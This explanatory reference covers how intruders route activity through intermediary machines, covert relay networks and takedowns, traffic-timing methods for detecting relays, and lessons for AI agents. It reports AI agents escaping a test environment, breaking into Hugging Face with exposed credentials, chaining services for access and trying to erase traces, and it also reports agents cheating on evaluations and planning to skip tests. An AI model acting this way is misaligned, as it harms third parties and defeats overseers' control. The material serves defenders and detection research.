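# AI agents and stepping-stone infrastructure: how staging through intermediaries works and where it can be detected

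## What is stepping-stone infrastructure, and why would an AI agent use it?

Stepping-stone infrastructure is the set of other people's machines, accounts and services that someone works through on a computer network to hide the origin of their activity from the target. It can include hacked office computers, rented servers, stolen accounts and ordinary public websites. Spies and criminals have worked this way for decades. In 2026, AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and software carries them out, did so too. One of the first closely recorded cases dates from August 1986 and already had most of the features that make the practice hard to catch.

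Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a California research institute that did no classified work. That month, he recalled in a C-SPAN interview, *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), one machine's accounts were off by 75 cents. Somebody had added a user account without a billing address. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll (1988) writes that the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, then reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's computers. Stoll's group deleted the odd account, but the trouble continued. A stranger with a system manager's powers was trying to alter the accounting records. The group captured his keystrokes with printers attached to the incoming lines and decided not to lock him out.

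He was using the laboratory as a "hub", in Stoll's word, to reach MILNET, the US military's unclassified network. Over ten months the group watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. About half of the computers were unavailable when he tried them. His methods were crude. On the 220 he could reach, he tried obvious account names and passwords, which let him into about 5 percent, or roughly 11. He also searched the systems he entered for ways into others, and passwords that people had left in files and saved e-mail probably account for many of the other break-ins.

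The intruder was Markus Hess, who sold what he found to the Soviet Union, and tracing him took nearly a year. The trail led from Berkeley to a nearby port of Tymnet, a commercial data network, and then over the telephone to a defence contractor in Virginia whose internal network let any user dial out through its modems. When the contractor tightened access, Hess came back through other links, which pointed to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up line in another German city.

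The attempted break-in looked to the Security Center like the work of someone in Berkeley because the laboratory's computer was serving as a **stepping stone**. A stepping stone is someone else's machine, account or service, which an actor works through so that the target does not see where the activity comes from. The contractor's modems served as a **relay**, an intermediary that passes traffic or messages between two parties. The passwords were **credentials**, which also include the keys and tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is acting. An ordinary user account on a newly entered machine gave Hess a **foothold**, an initial, limited ability to act inside a system, from which he could seek wider access. His **command channel**, the route by which instructions reach a compromised machine and results come back, was his login session, so a printer on the line could record nearly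 all of it.

**Staging** means gathering the access, storage, tools and relays an action will need before taking it. Hess, for example, created a privileged account on an obscure gateway computer and left it untouched for six months before using it to enter other machines. An administrator who noticed the account in its first week would have had almost six months to respond before Hess used it.

The term "stepping stone" also has a more neutral technical sense. *Detecting Stepping Stones* (Zhang and Paxson, 2000) uses it for any intermediate computer in a chain of logins, whether a person or a program is logging in. The paper's method for spotting such chains from the timing of traffic found a great many legitimate ones, because users at large sites routinely log in to one machine through another. An intermediary by itself is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. The important question is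 whether its owner agreed to the use, and traffic alone is rarely enough to answer it.

An intruder may also go through somebody else's machine to reach other networks, not only to hide. Berkeley gave Hess a path to MILNET and helped him conceal himself. Stoll could not tell which Hess valued more, and wrote that the tangle of connections showed an effort to cover his tracks "or at least his search for new networks to exploit." With AI agents, the search for access becomes more prominent.

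### What an agent needs to keep working

In a tool-using agent, software runs an AI model in a loop. The model receives a description of the task and a record of what has happened so far, and responds with an action, such as running code or fetching a web page. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, often many times. Typical tools include browsers, compilers and programming interfaces to other services, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on investigating agents that have gone wrong.

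Four parts keep the loop going: a model that answers, a machine that runs the actions, network access, and credentials. If the model stops answering, there is no next step, and without a machine to run them, the steps remain text. An agent without network access can act only on the computer it is already on, and one without credentials can reach only what is public. Engineers can grant these parts separately. OpenAI describes a research environment meant to give each agent a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software, while separate controls governed what the agent could reach over the network.

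An intermediary can supply any of the four, though some more easily than others. A rented or hacked server provides the machine. Any service that fetches or forwards data on request can provide network access, and credentials can come from people who have exposed them or had them stolen. The model is harder to supply. Some developers keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, under their own control. An intermediary can then provide at most an account for calling the model, and every step of the agent's work still passes through servers run by the developer or a partner. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with a powerful enough machine can run such a model, so a hacked or rented server may supply the model along with everything else.

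The best-known case so far combined OpenAI's own models with other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By OpenAI's account, they used credentials that other people had left exposed online. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction from public evidence, adds that the agents chained online services together for internet access and turned Hugging Face's own machines into reusable infrastructure.

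An AI agent may use stepping-stone infrastructure simply because it lacks something its task seems to require, whereas a human intruder usually has something to hide. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of work by the AI evaluation group METR, attributes such behavior to training, because developers reward models for being very aggressive about solving a problem, or about convincing people that they have solved it, with whatever means they can find. METR's agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". This is good evidence that agents take shortcuts under pressure, but much weaker evidence that they want computing power or secrecy for their own sake, because cheating was a way to finish the tasks.

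An agent with no wish to hide sometimes leaves an obvious trail, but defenders can't count on it. Swarm traces also found that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to remove traces of their work.

### Who is in charge of the agent

The same stepping stone calls for different monitoring depending on who, if anyone, wants the agent to use it.

**A person directs an agent to attack.** The agent carries out what the person intends, and the intermediaries hide where the attack comes from, as they did in 1986. Anyone monitoring such an agent has to treat the customer as the adversary, because the account may be under a false name, the request may come with a cover story, and asking the account holder about the activity may only warn them. Useful evidence comes from the pattern of requests over time and from links between accounts set up to look unrelated.

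**An agent on an ordinary task oversteps its limits.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a case with no attacker, in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. In a UK safety evaluation, agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026). The Hugging Face break-in is another example, since the agents were trying to solve an evaluation that OpenAI had set them.

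The operator in these cases is honest and usually holds the best evidence, which is the log of the agent's actions and, if the model writes one, its chain of thought (the working text it produces before acting). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives another example, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought during an evaluation contained a strategy for cheating by skipping the tests of its code. A monitor reading that text could have caught the plan before the agent acted. But nobody has a reason to check this evidence when the customer is in good standing.

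*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of activity that the phrase "rogue AI" tends to blur. Two have already happened. Agents have broken into other people's systems, and they have broken out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. Sourbut considers the other two still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. These are full escape, where an agent runs outside anyone's control, and the infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider. An agent that has broken out of a sandbox has not fully escaped if its operator can still stop it. OpenAI was still running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and could stop them once its staff understood what was happening.

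A fully escaped agent would have no operator to call or contract to cancel. It would also need all four parts continuously, on machines that someone owns, so the main signs of it would be unexplained servers, bills and logins. If it ran on a copy of the model's weights, the developer would see none of its requests.

### Why each party sees one link

A monitoring point is an organisation or system placed so that it can observe part of an agent's activity. Three recur in almost any chain:

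- The model provider, the company that serves the model, handles the agent's instructions, the model's answers and its requests to use tools.
- A cloud or hosting provider sees customers create and pay for machines, and it carries the network traffic of those machines.
- Logins and requests for access tokens go to an identity provider, a service that issues credentials and decides whether to accept them.

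Each added intermediary splits the record into more pieces held by different owners. Stoll's account is detailed enough to show who held which pieces in 1986.

| Link in the chain | What the intruder used it for | Trace available there |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Way station to MILNET | An account with no billing address; later, printouts of his keystrokes |
| Defence contractor in Virginia | Outbound modems | Telephone bills listing hundreds of short calls |
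| Tymnet | Carrying his connections to Berkeley | The calling address behind a session |
| University of Bremen | Links to networks abroad | Incoming connections from another German city, although he had switched off the accounting |
| Bundespost, the German post office | Telephone line | The individual telephone, if the call lasted long enough |

None of these organisations could have reconstructed the chain from its own row alone. The last organisation needed a long call, which it got only because Stoll's group planted files of fake military research that Hess spent more than an hour reading.

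Stoll compared the contractor's telephone bills with records from other sites and found that the attacks had begun many months before Berkeley noticed anything. The interval between the first observable sign of staging and the harm it prepares for is the **lead time**. Here it was long, but it helped no one because the contractor had no reason to read its bills as a record of break-ins.

Some of the failure was neglect. Operating systems of the day could record failed logins, yet only five sites, 1 to 2 percent by Stoll's count, contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. Several military sites had noticed intruders on their telephone lines but had not bothered to trace them. Still, even a more careful administrator at a target would have seen only a connection from Berkeley, and would have had to rely on someone there to look further.

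An owner who investigates an intrusion further has to pay for the work. Stoll told C-SPAN that when he called the FBI, the agent asked how much money he had lost and, on hearing the answer, told him to go away. Stoll put the cost of the computing time, network time and tracing at over $100,000. Other agencies found the problem interesting but said it was "not our bailiwick". The owner of a stepping stone is often the person best placed to observe the intruder and the one with the least to lose, because the serious damage happens on other people's machines. Even a conscientious owner has to choose between shutting the intruder out and watching him. Shutting him out protects the next victim for a while but ends the chance of learning who is behind the attack. The owner can collect more evidence by leaving access open, but Stoll worried that doing so might make the laboratory a party to the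 break-ins that followed.

Each party similarly sees only part of an agent's activity. The model provider may see a request for code that logs in to a server without knowing whose server it is. The host sees one of its machines connecting outward but not the task behind the connection. The identity provider sees a valid password used from an unfamiliar address, as it would if an employee logged in on a business trip. Even the company running the agents can be slow to link the events. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and concluded only the next day that the two were probably connected.

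## What have botnets and state espionage networks taught defenders about intermediaries?

Hess reached Berkeley through a handful of links, whereas a state espionage group today may have hundreds of thousands of relays to choose from. These relays form a **covert network**, a large and changing set of compromised or rented devices, which security companies also call an operational relay box (ORB) network. The main official account is *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, an advisory that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in April 2026 with 15 partner agencies from nine other countries. The agencies believe that most of the hacking groups they link to China now use such networks. Other states use them too, including Russia, whose military intelligence hid behind hundreds of small-office routers until a US operation in January 2024, according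 to the US Justice Department.

### How the networks are built and who runs them

Most of the devices are routers in homes and small offices. The rest include web cameras, video recorders, firewalls and network storage devices. Many have reached "end of life", meaning the manufacturer no longer issues security updates, but they still work and their owners keep them.

The agencies describe a layout that most of the networks share. An actor connects to an entry node, typically a rented virtual server. The network forwards the traffic through several compromised devices and releases it from an exit node, usually in the same region as the target. The target sees only a nearby connection, perhaps from "a home router right down the street", as an analyst at the security company Mandiant put it in Computer Weekly's *ORBs*. Groups use the networks to scan for weak systems, deliver and control malware,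 and carry stolen data out. They also use them to browse the web and research a victim without leaving a trail.

Google-owned Mandiant sorts the networks by how their administrators get the machines. Some use leased servers, others use hacked devices, and a few use both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection*. The administrators are often contractors who sell access to several espionage groups at once. One such contractor, the publicly traded Beijing company Integrity Technology Group, ran a network that researchers named Raptor Train. It also built an online application where customers could log in and control infected devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. The FBI also holds the company responsible for break-ins attributed to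 the group Flax Typhoon, which would make it an intruder as well as a supplier.

A supplier can provide spies with intermediaries without hacking anything. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster*, from August 2026, describes one supplier, possibly based in Nanjing, that buys premium subscriptions to a commercial proxy service. People in China use such services to get around the state's internet filter, and the spies' traffic travels among that of ordinary customers streaming video. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, can see this kind of pattern because Lumen, a US telecommunications company, carries a good part of the internet's long-distance traffic.

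Groups used to buy servers one at a time for their own use, so once a defender tied a server to a group, the defender could also attribute everything else the group did from it. The agencies say groups moved to covert networks because they are cheap, low-risk and deniable. Much of the deniability comes from sharing, because an address can then identify the network without identifying the group behind a particular attack. Sharing also spares each group the work of building and maintaining relays, but it makes the groups dependent on a supplier. Lumen points out that taking down one quartermaster's network would weaken several espionage campaigns at once.

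### Why lists of bad addresses fail

An **indicator of compromise** (IOC) is a trace, such as a network address, that defenders use to recognise a known intruder. For years defenders have shared lists of such addresses and blocked them. Against covert networks they face "IOC extinction", which the NCSC's *Executive Summary* (2026) explains as indicators disappearing as quickly as defenders discover them.

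The term comes from Mandiant, which found in 2024 that an address could belong to a relay for as little as 31 days. If a company spends two weeks investigating an intruder's address, and an agency publishes it three weeks later, a relay that lasted only 31 days will be gone before anyone blocks it. Some of the turnover is accidental, since owners patch or replace their devices, but some is deliberate. Mandiant believes Chinese contractors compete on how much of their network they can replace each month.

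However, the 31 days are the low end. Mandiant's analyst put the usual life of a network's entrances and exits at 60 to 90 days, so a list only a few days old should still catch many such relays, though a list that is never updated fails. Command servers, which send instructions to compromised machines, can disappear faster than relays. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) measured how long the command servers of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that intruders often misuse, stayed reachable, and found a median of six days on the most common port.

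Even a fully up-to-date blocklist can block innocent people who share the listed addresses. The NSA (2026), one of the partner agencies, notes that legitimate users also browse through the networks and devices involved. The owner of a hacked router is a victim, and may be a customer or employee of the organisation doing the blocking. Internet providers also reassign home IP addresses, so an old entry can block a household that never had an infected device.

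Mandiant recommends tracking the network the way defenders track a hacking group. The network's administrators have habits in where they rent servers, how they register them and which services they run, and these habits can outlast any single address.

### What the agencies advise

The April advisory sorts its advice by the size of an organisation and the risk it faces:

- Every organisation should map the devices at the edge of its network and learn what normally connects to them, especially to the virtual private network (VPN) that staff use from outside. It should subscribe to a regularly updated feed of suspect addresses and require a second proof of identity for remote logins.
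- Larger or more exposed organisations should consider admitting remote workers only from approved addresses, checking the location, time zone and operating system behind each connection, and requiring a certificate installed on the employee's machine. The agencies also suggest "zero trust" rules, which check each request wherever it comes from, machine learning to flag unusual traffic, and exposing fewer systems to the internet.
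- The largest or most threatened organisations, if they already track state hackers, should track covert networks as adversaries in their own right. They can search their records for connections from addresses that host home routers or smart devices, and use summaries of network traffic to find new relays.

Most of these measures check whether a connection is normal for the organisation rather than whether its address is known to be bad. Some are weaker against the layout the agencies describe. A geographic filter does little when the exit node is in the target's own region. Checking whether anyone should be connecting from a home broadband address helps a factory more than a company whose staff work from home. A second login factor and a machine certificate are more effective because neither depends on where the connection appears to start.

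But they protect only the login, and an intruder who exploits a flaw in the VPN device itself may never need to log in. Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, from June 2026, describes a covert network whose operators stepped up scans of one manufacturer's equipment immediately after a new flaw was disclosed. Defenders can reduce this risk by keeping track of what is exposed, exposing less of it and patching quickly.

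### Preparation as a stage of its own

MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of intruder behaviour, divides an attack into stages by the intruder's goal. One stage, *Resource Development*, covers creating, buying or stealing the resources that support an operation, and is close to what this reference calls staging. Its entries include renting servers, using free trials of cloud services, opening accounts or taking over other people's, and hiring a botnet (a network of compromised machines under common control). Three of the four ATT&CK techniques that the April advisory lists for covert networks belong to this stage.

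In its entry on network devices, MITRE notes that someone who takes over a small-office router may have no interest in the network behind it and may only want to use the router against others. MITRE does not spell out what this means for defenders, but it follows fairly directly that almost everything in this stage happens on systems the eventual victim neither owns nor monitors. As in Hess's case, other people hold the records, though a hacked home router may have none.

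The first sign a victim could notice is usually a scan, but scans are so common that few people investigate them. They can be more useful to an observer who sees traffic across many networks. The quartermaster that Lumen observed ran a scanning system separate from its relays, and networks it had scanned later exchanged traffic with those relays. Lumen could connect the two because it saw both. A targeted university would have seen some stray probes and, later, a visitor from a commercial proxy service. The scanners also moved to new blocks of addresses every 30 days, so a local record of the probes would have been little help in recognising the later visit.

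### What happened after the takedowns

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, used the KV botnet to hide its origin while it gained access to US communications, energy, transport and water systems. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of US routers and blocked their contact with the botnet. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the protection was temporary because restarting a router would undo it and leave the device open to reinfection.

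The key evidence was traffic between the routers and their control servers, which Lumen could observe. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reconstructs the operators' attempt to rebuild the network. They worked for eight hours on 8 December, nearly ten on the 9th and one on the 11th. They contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the firewalls of one NetGear model then online worldwide. Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the operators' old and new control servers, and by the end of January 2024 it judged the main part of the network dead.

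That network has largely remained inactive, but a sister network called JDY, which the operators used for scanning, recovered. JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024, but by June 2026 it was back above 1,500 and included a much wider range of devices than the two Cisco models it began with. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations.

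Raptor Train, the Flax Typhoon network, was far larger. It had more than 260,000 devices in June 2024, according to Axios' *Chinese hacking "typhoons" threaten U.S. infrastructure* (2024), and its customers used it to make espionage look like household traffic. Black Lotus Labs had identified it in July 2023. In September 2024 the FBI took over its control servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malware. The operators flooded the FBI's systems with traffic and tried to move to new servers, which the bureau found within hours. They then "abandoned their botnet", FBI director Christopher Wray said in remarks reported by The Record. The April 2026 advisory mentions Raptor Train only in the past tense, but it also describes new networks appearing regularly, so the customers probably had other networks to use.

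A residential proxy service sells access to home internet connections, which its customers use as relays. Some customers want to collect data from websites, and many want to commit fraud or guess passwords without triggering an alarm. IPIDEA, based in China, paid app developers to include its software, which turned their users' devices into relays. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 threat groups using it. Later that month, Google used legal action to take some of IPIDEA's domains offline. The number of devices Lumen saw contacting IPIDEA fell from a daily average of 8.5 million to about 5 million, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*.

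IPIDEA was working again within hours. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites*, published that July, reported that a smaller loss, of 25 percent, lasted for months, and that by early July the network had passed its old size, with about 10 million addresses. A Lumen engineer said in CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow* that the team had never seen a botnet rebuild so fast.

Resale explains much of the recovery. Proxy companies sell one another access to their devices, so a company that loses its own can buy from competitors while it rebuilds. Lumen observed this at ASOCKS, a smaller service that Dutch police disrupted. The ASOCKS botnet never came back, but the company kept selling access with almost no interruption by using competitors' devices.

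The same thing seems to have happened to the devices behind NetNut, a service run by the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum Technologies. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains on 2 July 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimated that the network had at least two million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) found that NetNut lost 99.9 percent of its active addresses within three days, but that 79 percent of the addresses seen in its last two days appeared on rival networks within a fortnight. The figure was 86 percent in an ordinary period, so the takedown made a small difference. Layer3 Intel sells data on proxy networks and disputes Google's choice of targets, and a reappearing address may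 belong to a different device in the same home. Still, its result fits Google's concession that operators buy capacity from competitors.

Raptor Train's operators gave up when the FBI controlled their command servers and was already going after their replacements. IPIDEA lost domains and storefronts, but its suppliers and competitors stayed in business. Four cases are too few to show what makes a takedown last, but Google and Lumen have concluded that acting against one proxy company at a time achieves little.

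### What carries over to AI agents

People ran all of these networks, so applying their lessons to AI agents is inference, but some of the lessons should carry over with little change. An agent's traffic can come from an address with a clean record that innocent people also use, and the agent can prepare on systems the victim never sees. A list of addresses from the last incident will be about as outdated as it was for the networks people ran.

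Human operators have limited time to maintain a network. KV's operators worked 19 hours over four days, with breaks, and JDY's control servers went quiet for 15 days while the operators tried to save the main network. Lumen infers that they were busy elsewhere. An AI agent doesn't need sleep, and its operator can run more copies when there is more to do. It may not need a standing network at all if it can assemble relays from public services as it goes, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Mandiant's advice to study a network's behavior over months would then be much less useful, because the relays might exist for only one task.

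The contrast is smaller than it looks, though. Lumen described JDY's control as already "highly automated and nearly constant", and the Nanjing supplier also built its relays out of an ordinary commercial service. On a server linked to NetNut, Lumen found configuration files for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and scripts suggesting that the operators used AI to write applications and help run their systems. IPIDEA's staff needed only hours to resume operations. Software already does much of the routine work, and agents could take over the repair and improvisation that KV's operators had to do themselves.

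An agent that improvises a relay from a public service could be easier to catch at the relay than a spy behind a hacked home router, provided that somebody looks in time. The service's owner may keep logs and can close an account the same day, while the router's owner usually has no idea that anything is wrong. Researchers had 14 months between identifying Raptor Train and its takedown, but a service's owner might have only minutes to catch an agent that finds a relay and uses it in the same session.

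## How far can network traffic alone reveal a relay?

A relay sends out much the same traffic as it receives, so anyone who can observe both sides may be able to match them, even if the traffic is encrypted. The target can usually observe only one side, so matching is mainly useful to whoever runs the network the relay is on, such as a university, a company or an internet provider.

Researchers have worked on detecting relays from network traffic since the 1990s, and in tests they can often match live sessions accurately. On working networks, the main obstacle is the number of legitimate relays. AI agents add another because they can pass messages on without a live session.

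### Matching the content

*Detecting Stepping Stones* credits Staniford-Chen and Heberlein with the first method, from 1995. It relies on the text of an intruder's commands and the replies being the same on every link in the chain. If monitors at two points keep a small summary, or "thumbprint", of each connection's content, their operators can later compare these to see whether two connections belong to the same chain.

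Even when traffic is readable, the match is imperfect. Software along the way may translate some characters, and the lag between links can push part of a command into the next summary. If an intruder works on two machines through one relay, the incoming connection mixes the traffic for both and matches neither outgoing connection. Encryption is a bigger problem. SSH, the standard tool for encrypted remote login, encrypts each link separately, so the same command looks different on each.

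Zhang and Paxson also tried a computationally light version that searches for one line of text. Many systems show users the time and origin of their last login. That line is nearly unique, so finding it in two sessions at once suggests that one session runs through the other. On traffic from the University of California, Berkeley, the search found 20 relays and raised one false alarm, but it too needs text that the monitor can read.

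### Matching the timing

Their main method relies on pauses, which encryption leaves in place. People type unevenly. About a quarter of keystroke packets come at least half a second after the previous one, and 15 percent come at least a second after. When the typist resumes, every link in the chain becomes active at nearly the same moment. The method in *Detecting Stepping Stones* works as follows:

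1. A monitor on the link between a site and the internet reads packet headers and ignores the content. It discards pairs of connections that are unlikely to form a relay, such as two that both enter the site, or two users of the same server.
2. A connection counts as idle after half a second without new data. The next packet of data ends the idle period.
3. If two connections end idle periods within 80 milliseconds of each other, the monitor records a coincidence.
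4. The monitor divides the coincidences by the number of idle periods in whichever connection had fewer. The result must be at least 0.3.
5. For traffic in a given direction, the same connection must become active first each time, because data reaches one link before the other.
6. Some coincidences must also come in a row. If both connections touch the same local machine, the monitor requires at least two in a row, making up at least 2 percent of the idle periods counted in step 4. If there may be further links that it can't see between the two connections, it requires four in a row and 4 percent.

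Suppose one connection has 40 idle periods, another has 50, and 15 of them end together. The share is 15 out of 40, or 0.375, so the pair passes step 4. The monitor reports a relay only if the pair also shows the consistent order and the run of coincidences.

The researchers tested the method on recordings of Telnet and Rlogin, older remote-login systems that send text unencrypted, so the results could be checked by reading the text. One recording covered a day at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and held 3,831 connections. The researchers found 23 relay pairs in it using a slow comparison of the text, which they then checked by eye. The timing method found 21 of these pairs with no false alarms. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds.

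The university's recording held 7,319 connections from five and a half busy hours. The text comparison, which could read all the traffic, found 47 pairs. The timing method missed five of those but found 32 others, all real, bringing its total to 74 of the 79 known relays.

The results depend heavily on the settings, which Zhang and Paxson chose partly by experimenting on the university recording. In the search for chains with unseen links, the chosen settings produced no false matches, but requiring only one coincidence instead of four in a row produced 2,486. They say the method did about as well on other recordings, but they don't give those figures.

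### Measuring delays and marking traffic

In 2002 a researcher proposed estimating the length of a chain from how long responses take. A keystroke has to travel the whole chain before the response can come back, so each extra machine adds delay. Length is useful evidence because, as Mathews, Wright and Hopper argue in *Tracing the Chain* (2026), legitimate users rarely go through more than one or two machines, while an intruder gains cover from every additional one.

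It is hard to know what delay to expect, because one link across an ocean can add more delay than a chain of several machines in the same building. A monitor near the start of a chain gets the best measurements, but Mathews and colleagues say the delays on both sides of the monitor are still hard to estimate accurately.

A defender can also alter the traffic. One monitor delays or drops selected packets to give a flow a recognisable timing pattern, or "watermark", which another monitor looks for further along. *Detecting Stepping Stones* suggests confirming a suspicion by briefly delaying one of two suspect connections and checking whether the other pauses too. Peng, Ning and colleagues (2005) combined a timing watermark with packet matching, and could still link live sessions despite meaningless extra packets and limited disturbance to the timing.

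Marking has drawbacks that passive observation avoids. It slows traffic, including that of innocent users, and the mark has to survive ordinary network delays. The second monitor also has to be configured in advance to detect the mark. In a chain like Hess's, a laboratory, a contractor, a commercial network and a foreign university would have had to agree on a mark beforehand.

### How many packets are enough

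All of these methods become more reliable with more traffic, so a defender needs to know when to stop collecting and act. The theoretical work starts from the fact that an intruder can delay data only so long before a live session becomes unusable. In 2002, Donoho and colleagues used this limit to separate short-term timing, which an intruder can scramble, from the longer pattern of activity, which should survive.

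In 2004 theorists used the mathematics of random walks to prove that a polynomial number of packets is enough to match two connections confidently, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of wrongly matching an unrelated pair. "Polynomial" means that the number of packets needed grows as a fixed power of the quantities involved, which is much slower than exponential growth.

Suppose a relay can delay a packet only so long, and at most *p* packets arrive in that time. If the relay neither adds nor loses packets, the gap between the incoming and outgoing counts can never drift by more than *p*. For two unrelated but equally busy connections, the next packet is equally likely to belong to either, so the gap wanders as if someone were tossing a coin. On average it takes (*p* + 1)² packets to drift beyond *p*. At least half of unrelated pairs will therefore have done so after twice that many, and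 each further batch of the same size removes at least half of those that remain. To bring the chance of a false accusation down to *δ*, it is enough to observe

2(*p* + 1)² × log₂(1/*δ*) packets.

With *p* = 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the test needs about 4,800 packets. Real connections don't fit the coin-toss model exactly, and extra packets on one side distort the count. The 2004 work also calculated how many extra packets an intruder would have to send to escape detection.

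### What a neural network adds

In April 2026 Mathews and colleagues published results for a detector that learns what to compare. It divides up to 36 seconds of each flow into 30-millisecond slices and counts the packets and bytes sent each way in each slice. Because every slice covers a fixed length of time, the slices line up on both sides of a relay even if the relay splits or merges packets.

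A neural network then converts each flow into sets of numbers. In training it receives three flows at a time: a starting flow, one from the same chain and one from a different chain. It incurs a penalty unless the two related flows end up closer together than the unrelated ones by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, distance to related flow − distance to unrelated flow + margin)

A smaller network looks at the similarities between two new flows and decides whether they match.

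No public dataset had enough detail for training, so the researchers simulated their own data. They made five sets of at least 10,000 chains, each chain with one to three intermediaries. The size and spacing of the data bursts came from SSH traffic recorded at a hacking competition. Four sets each used a single method of carrying the traffic, and the fifth mixed the methods. The researchers used 9,000 chains from each set for training and 1,000 for testing.

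The table gives the percentage of relays the detector caught at a given rate of false matches. "One machine" means the detector compared traffic entering and leaving a single relay. "Across a network" means it compared traffic entering the network with traffic leaving a machine that might be several links further on.

| How the relay carried traffic | One machine, 1 false match in 1,000 | Across a network, 1 in 1,000 | Across a network, 1 in 100,000 |
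|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 99.6 | 99.2 | 71.0 |
| Plain TCP connections | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ICMP, normally for network diagnostics | 100 | 99.2 | 71.4 |
| DNS, normally for looking up site names | 91.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 |
| A mixture | 99.2 | 74.8 | 17.4 |

The best earlier neural detector caught only 32 percent of SSH relays across a network at one false match in 1,000. The improvement seems to come mostly from the time slices and from looking at the whole sequence, because a simpler neural network with both did nearly as well on most traffic. Changing the training to reward similar development over time raised the strictest SSH result from 71 to 94.6 percent and the mixed result from 17.4 to 41.3 percent, but did not improve the DNS result.

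DNS relays were so hard to detect because the software carrying the traffic did not forward everything as it arrived. One end repeatedly polled the other to check for waiting data, which disrupted the timing that the detector relied on. When the researchers excluded every chain with a DNS link, detection on the mixed set rose above 95 percent, even at the strictest level.

Other disruptions to timing also made detection harder, extra packets moderately and irregular delays much more. Mathews and colleagues suggest looking for the disruption itself in such cases, since heavily altered SSH traffic no longer resembles ordinary SSH.

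The larger reason for doubt is that every unrelated pair in the test came from two simulated attack chains, so the test didn't show whether the detector could distinguish a relay from a backup, a video stream or a database query. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary traffic could produce more false matches. The results in the strictest column also depend on few errors, because pairing the start of one of 1,000 test chains with the end of another gives about a million pairs, and one in 100,000 of those is only ten.

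They also trained a separate neural network to estimate chain length. It was right about 92 percent of the time for SSH and 80 percent for DNS, so it could still give a rough estimate where matching had failed. None of the chains had more than three intermediaries, so the researchers did not test the chains of five or six links that they regard as especially suspicious.

### Why most alarms are false

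Malicious relays are rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections, of which 50 are malicious relays. A detector catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else:

- True alarms: 50 × 0.99, or about 50.
- False alarms: 999,950 × 0.001, or about 1,000.

Under 5 percent of the alarms are real. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 175 hours to find the 50 relays.

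Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few relays. With one false alarm in 100,000 and a detection rate of only 71 percent, there would be about 36 true alarms and ten false ones. The number of false alarms could be much higher in practice, because the neural detector's error rates apply to pairs of connections. Berkeley averaged about 20,000 Telnet and Rlogin connections a day in 2000, which makes nearly 200 million possible pairs. A detector that compared them all would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day at that rate. The simple rules that Zhang and Paxson use to discard impossible pairs are therefore essential, and so is comparing only connections that are open at the same time.

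A detector can also correctly identify a relay that no intruder is using. Zhang and Paxson had expected that a stepping stone would usually lead them to someone trying to hide, and later called this "woefully optimistic". The university had more than 100 stepping stones a day, and virtually all of them were legitimate. Some people outside the university needed to reach machines that accepted connections only from inside. Others seemed to start each new login from wherever they were already logged in, out of habit. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia, and from there back to Berkeley.

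Many organisations require administrators to reach sensitive systems through an intermediate machine called a jump host. Better traffic matching can't distinguish a jump host from a malicious relay, because both are relays. To tell them apart, a site needs rules about who may connect through which machine and to where. A factory with one approved jump host could investigate every other relay, but a university with thousands of independent users would struggle to write such rules.

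The laboratory did find one use for the method that required no judgment about motives: detecting people who logged in over an unencrypted connection and then opened an encrypted one from there. These people had usually typed the password for the encrypted connection where anyone monitoring the first connection could read it. The laboratory added this check to its routine security work and received numerous alerts a day. The researchers traced at least one break-in to a password exposed this way at another site.

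### Agents that don't need a live session

None of these tests used an agent's traffic, but an agent that works through an ordinary remote login may be about as easy to match as a person. Waiting for the model between actions would also produce the bursts and pauses that the timing method needs.

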